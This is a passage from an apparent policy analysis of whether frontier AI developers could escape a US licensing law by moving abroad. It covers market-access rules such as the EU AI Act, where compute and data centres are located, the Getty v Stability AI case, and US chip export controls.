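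The company's better argument may be that the threat isn't foreign. The emergency must have its source substantially outside the United States, and an American company would be reacting to an American law. The government would answer that the danger is another country gaining control of frontier AI. Redwood Research expects that answer to be enough because the condition has been read broadly in the past. Judges may also consider classified evidence that the company never sees.

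Even a company with a winning case might be unable to wait for the judgment. President Trump announced the first IEEPA tariffs in February 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but put their rulings on hold, so the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026. A developer whose transfers were frozen for a year could fall far behind its competitors before it won its case.

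### New companies and other countries

The argument applies to companies that already have a great deal to lose in the United States, but much less to companies that start elsewhere. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and the American government didn't try to stop them. Researchers who leave like this cannot lawfully take their employer's secrets, and they still need money and chips, but they have no American data centres for the president to hold. If founders believed that a successful American laboratory could never leave, a few might start abroad.

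The argument also does not apply easily to other governments. The United States can threaten a departing company because it controls technology that chipmakers need and because banks around the world depend on access to its financial system. Britain has no comparable control over the chip supply. An American state that adopted its own licensing law would be in an even weaker position because it could not stop a developer from moving to a state without such a law.

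Finally, the post considers whether companies can leave the United States, but not whether they can move training runs abroad. An American developer that trains a model in Abu Dhabi keeps its bank accounts and most of its staff at home, and the US government may even have approved the export of the chips.

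## The argument that moving does not escape the rules

A government doesn't need to stop developers from training a model abroad if it can keep that model off the market at home. If Congress required a license to sell frontier models in the United States, Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, would gain nothing by moving to Abu Dhabi unless it also gave up its American customers.

The EU AI Act already applies to sales in this way. It also covers AI systems that a company runs from outside the EU if people use the systems' output in the EU, which is one reason *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers the Act relevant to firms worldwide.

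### From car exhausts to the Brussels effect

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules in one large market can spread to others. A 1970 federal law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's and again let the state set stricter ones. By 1994 twelve eastern states had asked to adopt the newer Californian limits. Vogel called this the California effect. The law professor Anu Bradford later named the European version the Brussels effect.

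Both effects can be *de jure*, when other governments copy the law, or *de facto*, when companies follow it everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. For example, many companies print California's cancer warnings on goods sold throughout the United States.

The reply to the relocation argument depends only on a company having to obey the rule for whatever it sells in the regulated market, not on either form of the Brussels Effect. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that few countries have copied the AI Act, with Peru the main exception and Canada and Brazil still drafting. European officials hoped for more, but a developer in San Francisco must still comply with the Act to sell in Paris.

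### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argued that a rule spreads through companies' own choices when five conditions hold. Josephson's 2022 paper, *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, explains these conditions and applies them to state law.

The argument requires a regulated market that is too valuable to abandon. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more. They also cite an estimate that the EU and the United States together account for more than half of AI spending, so the American share is probably larger. Market size gives a government power only over things it can keep out of its market. Bradford contrasts this with human rights in North Africa, where the EU has had little success because the abuses never pass through a European market.

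The government must also be able to write workable rules and enforce them. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, and up to 3 percent for providers of general-purpose models, but large fines are not enough without enforcement. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report which found that 98 percent of the major data protection cases referred to Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. Officials in Brussels also cannot easily inspect a data centre in Texas or Abu Dhabi where a frontier model is trained. They can test the finished model, but they depend largely on the developer's documents to learn what happened during training.

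Bradford's third condition is a political preference for strict standards, since a rule no stricter than everyone else's changes nothing abroad. The EU meets this condition for frontier AI more clearly than the United States, where Congress has yet to pass any of its three main proposals.

The fourth condition is that companies cannot avoid the rule by moving whatever it regulates. Bradford calls such a target inelastic. Hazardous waste is elastic, because its producers can ship it to a country with weaker enforcement. Whether frontier AI meets the condition depends on how legislators write the law. Josephson thought that developers could easily evade a rule on models built in California, and noted that Google listed no data centres in the state but two just across the border in Nevada. Developers could not escape a rule on models entering California by moving, because their customers would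 still be there. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that business customers are more mobile than consumers, since a multinational can shift some operations to a country where it can buy what it wants.

Finally, the product must be hard to split by market. The obstacle can be legal, since two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe. It can also be technical, as when Google cannot reliably tell which of its data comes from Europeans, or economic, as when a second production line costs too much. Frontier models meet this condition for only some duties.

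### Duties on training and duties on deployment

A developer trains a model once and then serves it in many countries. Siegmann and Anderljung compare making a separate version for one market to a fork in the production process. An early fork, such as training on different data, means repeating most of the expensive work, while a late fork can be very cheap. Tesla, for instance, limited Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

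A company that stays in the regulated market will offer the compliant version everywhere if this earns more than keeping a second version for other countries. Suppose Tern earns $3 billion a year, 15 percent of it in the EU. A European rule on training data makes its model slightly worse, which would cost it 2 percent of its $2.55 billion in sales elsewhere, or $51 million, in the year before it replaces the model. A second training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $420 million at $2 per chip per hour. Tern therefore trains one model, and customers in Brazil get the European version. If the rule instead required a filter that refuses certain requests, and Tern could maintain a separate European setting for $5 million, it would keep two versions.

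| Duty | Stage | Can a developer confine it to one country? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training data | Before and during training | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting the weights from theft | From training onwards | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Mostly after training | The cost arises once, and the results are useful everywhere |
| Refusal filters and notices that the user is talking to an AI | Deployment | Yes, cheaply |
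| Permission to release | Before launch | Yes, by launching elsewhere first |

A developer would therefore find it hard to escape a release licence by moving, but easy to limit the licence's effect to one country. Tern could sell its model in Europe and Japan while American officials examined it. A slow release licence would probably lead developers to withhold models from the country that requires it rather than relocate.

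Permission to train is different because training happens only once. A country could refuse to admit any model trained without its permission, wherever the training took place. Developers would then have to decide before training whether they wanted access to that market. Other governments might see this as interference. OpenAI made a similar objection when Britain considered applying its copyright rules to models trained abroad.

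Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to put up with EU rules on products. In the same report, they thought research would probably leave the EU if it were regulated there whether or not a product ever reached the market. This supports the opponents of licensing on one point, because a licence for domestic training, with no condition on sales, gives developers a real reason to train elsewhere.

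### What forecasters expected in 2022

When the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a de facto effect for parts of it, most confidently for medical devices, and for duties such as documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. They expected little effect on credit scoring or government systems, which mostly have local suppliers. For general-purpose models, they thought an effect likely in some cases, depending on whether the final Act covered such models, which it does, and whether compliance meant changing how developers trained them.

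Engler expected less in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a think-tank analysis from the same year, arguing that manufacturers have good reason to keep a single production line but software developers can vary code much more easily. A company that builds separate hiring tools for different clients could follow the Act only for its European ones. LinkedIn would find this harder, because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users. Engler expected notices identifying chatbots to spread widely, but with minor consequences. A frontier model is like LinkedIn in that one set of weights serves every country, but the developer can vary the filters and settings added after training, as with the hiring tools.

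Josephson gave rough probabilities that three kinds of Californian rule would change what companies offered outside the state:

- **Safety duties for models trained on Californians' personal data:** about 80 percent, because developers cannot reliably find and remove that data.
- **Safety duties above a compute threshold:** about 20 percent.
- **Risk-based rules like the EU's:** about 80 percent.

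Josephson's low figure for compute thresholds was based partly on politics. Josephson spent about an hour looking for serious discussion of regulating models by size and found none. Three years later, California passed SB 53, which uses such a threshold. Josephson's other reason is still somewhat persuasive. A developer could give Californians a smaller model, or a copy saved partway through training, that fell below the threshold. But its customers there might then switch to a rival's full model.

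These forecasts mostly concern duties that a company can meet by spending money on its product. None was about a licence, which can also make a company wait for approval. Josephson left licensing large training runs as a question for further research.

Evidence since then is suggestive at best. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. But mentioning a law is much easier than changing a product to comply with it, and the article also notes that some American firms responded to earlier European digital laws by redesigning only their European services. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) doubts that the Act will become the world's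 standard, partly because many of its provisions remain open-ended, and expects governments to borrow selectively from one another instead.

### Models that a company never sells

The most serious gap in this argument is that a law on sales doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only for its own research. Such a model could be more capable than anything on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

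Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". One of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law) treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. But the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and the same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

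Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover much internal use that falls outside the research exemption. Even on this reading, the Act would apply only if the use had some connection to the EU, such as employees in Paris who use the model or receive research it produced abroad. A developer with no European staff could avoid that connection.

If a developer eventually sells a model, the law can still impose duties that cover the period before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies that sign it to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Such duties don't reach a model that the company only ever uses internally. A company could sell its older models to pay for research and keep its best one to itself.

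To cover that model, legislators can regulate the developer as well as its sales. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But a company might avoid a rule on developers by moving abroad. Legislators could prevent this by barring a company from selling any model in the United States unless it also met safety duties for the models it kept internal, wherever it ran them. A company that wanted American revenue would then have to meet those duties even if it moved its research to Abu Dhabi, although officials would have trouble finding a model that it chose to hide.

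### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes its weights, people in other countries can download them for free. The AI Act can still apply, because it covers models made available in the course of a commercial activity, even at no charge. But enforcement is difficult, because a developer that earns nothing in Europe has little to lose from being excluded from the European market, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

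A government can instead regulate the local businesses that host the model or build products on it, and these businesses may then demand information from the developer. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) describes how European clients can pass monitoring and assurance requirements to foreign suppliers by contract, even where the Act does not directly bind the supplier. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expected that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's general-purpose model might need documents about how the developer trained it. A government can put this kind of pressure on a bank or a hospital, but not on a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

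Publishing weights to escape a licence would also be expensive for most leading American developers. They make money by selling access to their models, and publication would let other companies sell access to the same models for less.

### Countries with small markets

A threat to exclude a developer from a market works only if the market is worth more to the developer than the cost of compliance. If Tern earned $20 million a year in a small country and a licence there cost it $30 million a year, it would leave that market. Some cryptocurrency exchanges similarly left the New York market when the state introduced its BitLicense.

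California is in a much stronger position than most states to license AI models because of its economy, which produced $3.6 trillion a year in early 2022, more than any country except the United States, China, Japan and Germany. A developer could avoid a Californian licence for training models by using a data centre in Nevada, but avoiding a licence for selling them would be costly because it would mean giving up sales in California.

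A smaller country can reduce the cost of its rules by accepting approvals from a larger one. New Zealand, for example, recognises the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets European safety standards, so products with the mark need no additional check. A country that accepted American or European licences for frontier models would add little cost or delay of its own, but it would have to rely on a foreign regulator's judgement.

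## Where frontier models have been trained and why

Redwood Research's claim that frontier developers cannot leave the United States rests partly on how much computing power is there. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share has been rising, and was 78 percent for the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

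These are shares of chips, weighted by speed. A country's share of frontier training could be quite different, because most AI chips do other work.

### Following chips through customs

Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the bare silicon to its memory and wiring. When the finished goods cross a border, customs officers record their type, value and destination. Epoch AI uses these records to estimate each country's imports, then adds domestic production, which the records don't cover.

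Counting chips alone overstates China's share of AI computing power. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and has to work within export rules. The average chip in China therefore provides about half as much computing power as the average chip elsewhere.

This method can miss smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds evidence of smuggling in a mismatch between the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single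 Nvidia H100 chip.) Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, so even if the customs estimate missed every smuggled chip, adding them would raise China's share by about three percentage points, or eight at the top of the range, and the United States would still be far ahead.

An older method, which uses a list of known computing clusters, gives a similar American share. Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the clusters' combined performance was in the United States in May 2025 and 15 percent was in China. Such a list depends on what owners reveal, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the list's Chinese figures as a lower bound.

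### Location, ownership and use

Customs records show where a chip went, but not who owns it or what it is used for. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five companies are based in the United States, but some of that computing power is in data centres abroad.

AI developers often don't own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Anthropic also rents from a competitor, SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX. SpaceXAI owns the chips in a Memphis data centre, and Anthropic has used all of them since a deal in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

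Developers that rent data centres can move more easily than the size of those data centres suggests. If OpenAI stopped using a site in Texas, the landlord would be left with the building and the chips. OpenAI would not have to sell assets such as a power station, but it would still have to honour its contract and find other chips.

Training takes up only part of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million operating worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and models that anyone can download. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research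 and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs for its models.

A country with few chips could host a training run large enough to need a licence. A run at California's threshold would need about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, which is less than 3 percent of the capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

Staying at the frontier takes far more compute than reaching a licensing threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends held. The largest known site today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. A small country could much more easily host a developer that wanted to avoid a threshold than one that wanted to lead the field.

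### Known and likely training sites

Developers rarely announce where they trained a particular model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts work around this by finding data centers in satellite images, counting the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and checking the result against permits and company statements. But the images don't show who is using the computers, and contracts between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret.

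The table gives one site for each of eight developers. Its power figures cover the computers but not their cooling. Epoch AI supplies the estimates for the five largest American developers, and about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Developer | Place | Power | Owner or operator | Evidence that it trains there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle owns the chips; Crusoe built the campus | Strong for OpenAI's use of the site; individual runs undisclosed |
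| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Strong for the wider project; weaker for this site alone |
| Google | Pryor, Oklahoma | 368 MW | Google | Weak: use by Google DeepMind is speculative |
| Meta | New Albany, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Moderate: a large AI cluster, but Meta also needs chips to rank posts and ads |
| SpaceXAI | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | Strong: its main site, with reported training |
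| Mistral | Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 44 MW | Eclairion operates the campus | Moderate: the site is running, but which models it trained is unclear |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Santa Clara, California | About 1.5 MW | Cerebras operates the machines | Strong for one 2023 model |
| DeepSeek | China, exact site undisclosed | About 3 MW | DeepSeek | Strong for the chips behind one 2024 model; weak for the place |

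Anthropic's row is based partly on the company's statement that it uses over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. It is also based on Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which identifies the Indiana site as part of Project Rainier, the network that Amazon built for Anthropic. But Rainier also has sites in Pennsylvania and Mississippi, and most of its chips were serving customers in October 2025, according to Albergotti (2025), *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*. Some training probably takes place in Indiana, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much.

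It is even harder to tell where Google trained its models. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* marks Google DeepMind's use of the Oklahoma site as speculative, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* does the same for a 237 MW site in Nebraska. Google also runs a large cloud business and its own search products, so the fact that it built a site is weak evidence of which models it trained there.

*xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a newsletter on data centres by measuredai, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, ran a later stage of training for its Composer model at Colossus 2 in Memphis. Mistral's site is far smaller. ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026) reports that the site's first 44 MW are operating and that Mistral wants 200 MW across Europe.

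In 2023 the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its partners trained Jais, a model for Arabic and English, in California. This was the opposite direction from the one that opponents of licensing predict. The American chipmaker Cerebras built the cluster, called Condor Galaxy 1, and operated it under American law. Jais had 13 billion parameters, too few for a frontier model. Gulf countries have since planned much larger computing campuses of their own, which depend on American export licences.

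DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its December 2024 technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks. The model's size and the amount of training data imply a total of roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A three-megawatt site was enough to train a model that competed with leading American ones. DeepSeek's later models may have needed much more computing power, but V3 shows that a map of the largest data centres can leave out important training runs.

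A single training run may also be spread across several locations. measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that Meta has disclosed plans for clusters in which one run spans more than one region. datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several campuses as a growing focus of the industry. If Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, did the long first stage of training in Abu Dhabi and the later stages in Ohio, a licence for training "in the United States" would have to specify which stage counts. Otherwise, Tern could argue that the training took place wherever the rules were lighter.

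### Power, speed and money

Electricity is probably the scarcest thing a site needs. The computers at New Carlisle can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. TelcoNews reports that the site was chosen for its access to transmission lines and for supportive local government policies. The search for power has brought many new sites to the American Midwest and South, where they cluster near large power lines and fibre networks.

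Speed matters almost as much, because chips lose value while they sit unused until a building is ready. The sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that workers began clearing land at the Abilene site by the end of May 2024, that the first building was running in September 2025, and that all eight were probably running by November 2026. A developer that built abroad to avoid a new licence would face a similar wait, unless it could rent an existing site.

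Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. A company could in principle ship its servers to another country, but at a site the size of Abilene it would leave behind about $10 billion in property it cannot move.

The next round of building is largely American too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the five largest planned sites it tracks, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, with completion due in 2027 or 2028. A large foreign project could be missing, because the ranking leaves out projects where construction hasn't begun and Epoch AI's data covers the United States best. The sites Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. Still, a licensing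 law passed in 2027 would apply to companies that had already committed tens of billions of dollars to American sites.

### Chips, security and staff

A developer that can't get chips can make little use of power and money. China has no shortage of land or builders, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Some Chinese developers train models in Southeast Asia because chips are hard to get in China.

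Security is a reason to train models where the developer trusts the authorities and doesn't expect a war. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail data centre construction worldwide but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Developers also have to protect their model weights from theft, and more people might be able to steal them at a site under foreign control.

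Closeness to staff seems to matter least. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, more than a thousand miles from the sites in Abilene and New Carlisle. Researchers start and watch training runs over a network, so they don't need to live nearby, and the local staff mostly build and maintain the machines. OpenAI warned the British government that talent will concentrate where training takes place, but the fact that its own researchers have not moved to its Texas site counts against this. A foreign site might be different if its host made jobs or research offices a condition of cheap power.

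A country that licenses frontier AI could lose training runs without losing many researchers, which would make relocation less damaging than opponents of licensing suggest. But it also makes relocation easier, because a company can move a run without persuading its researchers to move.

### Whether AI safety rules have decided a site

The American sites are a poor test of whether safety rules drive training away, because those rules have given developers almost no reason to prefer one site over another. Construction at Abilene began before any American state had a frontier AI law in force. OpenAI has the same duties under California's SB 53 whether its chips are in Texas or San Jose. No licensing requirement for training is in force, so these sites provide no evidence of how developers would respond to one.

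Mistral is a slightly better test, since it has developed models in France while the EU AI Act imposes duties on them. But those duties would apply to any model it sold in Europe, even one it trained elsewhere. Its choice suggests only that the Act hasn't driven away a company that already wanted to be in Europe.

Environmental rules may have influenced the layout of one site, Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI, SpaceXAI's predecessor, put gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi to power the data centre quickly, possibly to get faster approval. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes seven 35 MW turbines running at a disused power plant in Southaven, with power lines connecting it to the data centre. If faster approval was the reason, xAI moved only the part of the project that needed the permit, and only by a few miles. A developer that needed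 a licence to train a model might likewise move only the training run.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright law provides a clearer case in which where a model was trained determined which rules applied. In 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law gives owners the exclusive right to copy their work in the United Kingdom, so the claim about training could succeed only if the copying had happened there.

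Stability said it had trained the model outside Britain, and Stable Diffusion's published documentation listed Amazon servers in the eastern United States. Some evidence suggested otherwise, so the court let Getty's claim go to trial. In June 2025, near the end of the trial, Getty dropped the claim for lack of evidence that any training had taken place in Britain. The judge therefore never decided whether training on the photographs would have infringed British copyright.

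Getty could still bring a claim over a model made abroad, because British law separately prohibits importing an infringing copy. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article and that people in Britain could download it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing like a model could be an article, but held that this model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about watermarks that appeared on some generated images. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

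The case supports opponents of licensing on one point, because a law tied to the place of training stopped applying to a British company that had rented servers in another country, without the company having to move its headquarters or give up British customers. The import claim, however, failed because of what the model contained, not because Stability had made it abroad. Parliament could require any model offered in Britain to meet a stated condition, regardless of the legal meaning of "copy".

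The case doesn't show that copyright led Stability to train overseas, and training in the United States did not protect the company from being sued. Getty also sued it there in 2023 and refiled that suit in California in August 2025.

### Local limits on data centres

American towns have begun to restrict data centres because of concerns about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are unrelated to what the models can do. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

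These votes followed earlier local disputes. By April 2026, Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans one of its seven American Stargate sites, had banned future data centres, and residents were opposing another of the seven sites, in Michigan. Epoch AI called political opposition a real factor for the project, along with financing and the supply of equipment.

It is too early to know where the projects that lost in November will go, since a replacement site usually takes more than a year to build. Most will probably stay in the country. A company turned away by one town can often find another on the same grid, and it doesn't need an export licence to send its chips there. Some of the factory jobs in Greenstone's study may also have moved between counties.

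SpaceX's plans fit this expectation but don't prove it. Baxtel's *xAI* reports that on 7 November, four days after the vote, SpaceX confirmed it was behind a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, that would draw up to 6 gigawatts. SpaceX did not say it chose Arizona because of a vote elsewhere, and the campus still needs approval. But the proposal shows that a developer looking for several gigawatts still considers the United States a good place to build.

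If enough towns refused data centres, building in the United States would cost more, and foreign sites with spare power would become more attractive. That could push training abroad even without an AI safety law. A federal training licence would apply nationwide, so a developer could not avoid it by moving to another county or state.

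## Chip export controls as a limit on training abroad

A developer that wanted to build outside the United States could find land and power in many countries. It would have much more trouble finding chips that American export law doesn't cover. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A server can go from there to Abu Dhabi without ever entering the United States, yet American officials can still require an export licence for the shipment. (An export licence is permission to send goods abroad. It is separate from the licence to train or release a model that this debate is about.)

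### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Commerce Department claims authority over foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the January 2025 version. That version covers an advanced chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that makes it, or any major component of that factory, is a product of such technology. The most advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so the rule covers nearly every chip suitable for frontier training.

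Officials measure how advanced a chip is by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

The January 2025 version extended the rule to chips going anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster points out that the government has since rescinded most of the changes it made at the same time but kept this one. American law also still applies to a chip after delivery. If a company in Abu Dhabi sells its servers to a buyer in the same country, the sale is an "in-country transfer", which can also need an export licence.

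A chip can be subject to American law without needing an export licence, because the requirement depends on where the chip is going and who will receive it. The American government could therefore block chip shipments to most places where a developer could train a frontier model, but it uses this power for only some of them.

A country can't easily avoid the export controls by designing its own chips and paying a Taiwanese factory to make them. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or they can rebut the presumption in another way. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, reduced the other ways to rebut it for designers in countries where its chip controls apply.

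*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, warns that the bureau has arguably used foreign direct product rules well beyond its ability to enforce them abroad. This is a bigger problem for software than for chips, because a handful of companies design, make and package nearly all the relevant chips, and they would lose a great deal by defying the United States.

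### The diffusion framework of January 2025

The Biden administration made the most ambitious use of this authority a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on which of three tiers the recipient was in.

The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could get chips almost freely. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and officials would normally refuse applications to export chips to them. Every other country was in the middle, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Singapore and several members of the EU, such as Poland.

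A company's tier depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was building. An Emirati company couldn't get top-tier treatment by building in France, and an American developer that moved its headquarters to Dubai would have lost top-tier treatment everywhere.

Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The cap applied to the total that officials had licensed since the start of 2025. A country could have its cap doubled by giving Washington security assurances. A single company could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without an export licence.

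Data-centre owners could apply for a status that let them exceed the country cap. Chips sent to these owners did not count towards it, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. The framework offered two kinds:

- **Universal status** was for companies from the top tier. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top-tier countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
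- **National status** was for companies from anywhere outside the bottom tier, and each approval covered one country. Its limits rose every quarter, but BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

That 12-month lag is the clearest sign that the government meant the framework to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries, while still allowing large data centres in middle-tier countries.

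The framework also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials would normally deny them to companies from outside the top tier. Published weights were exempt. So was any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

A second foreign direct product rule applied the weights control to models trained abroad on controlled chips. If Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, had trained a model in Abu Dhabi, it would still have needed American permission to send the weights to another country, unless an exception applied. The framework had one for companies from top-tier countries that kept the weights in a sufficiently secure facility. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would learn that the rule covered their models, let alone apply for an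 export licence.

### What the caps would have allowed in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed it about 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 29,000 H100s about 100 days, so a single cluster of 50,000 would have finished it in about 58 days.

The table compares the framework's routes for getting chips into one middle-tier country. The row for universal status assumes an American company that owns one million H100-equivalents. The row for national status uses the maximum the White House gave when it announced the framework, 320,000 chips per company over two years. The last column compares each total with the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

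| Route | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's exempt purchases in a year | 1,700 | 1,700 | 0.1% |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 58 | 3% |
| American company with universal status | 70,000 | 41 | 5% |
| Country cap, doubled | 100,000 | 29 | 7% |
| Company with national status | 320,000 | 9 | 21% |

Every route except the exempt purchases would have allowed a training run large enough to count as frontier AI under California's law, but none would have let a developer lead the field. Epoch AI projected that the largest run in late 2027 would be 50 times the country cap. The cap would also have shrunk each year relative to the market. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

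The framework would have done less to keep American training in the United States. A company with universal status could have put half of its computing power in Canada or Britain. Only companies with that status would have had to keep the other half at home, so a company that built only in allied countries could have avoided the requirement by using the exception for top-tier destinations.

### From withdrawal to the rules of November 2026

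Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Framework on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration told its enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The framework formally remained in place for the next 18 months, while companies relied on the government's statement that it would ignore most of it. Officials drafted another tiered system based on computing capacity but never adopted it, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

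In the meantime the government changed the rules one country or company at a time.

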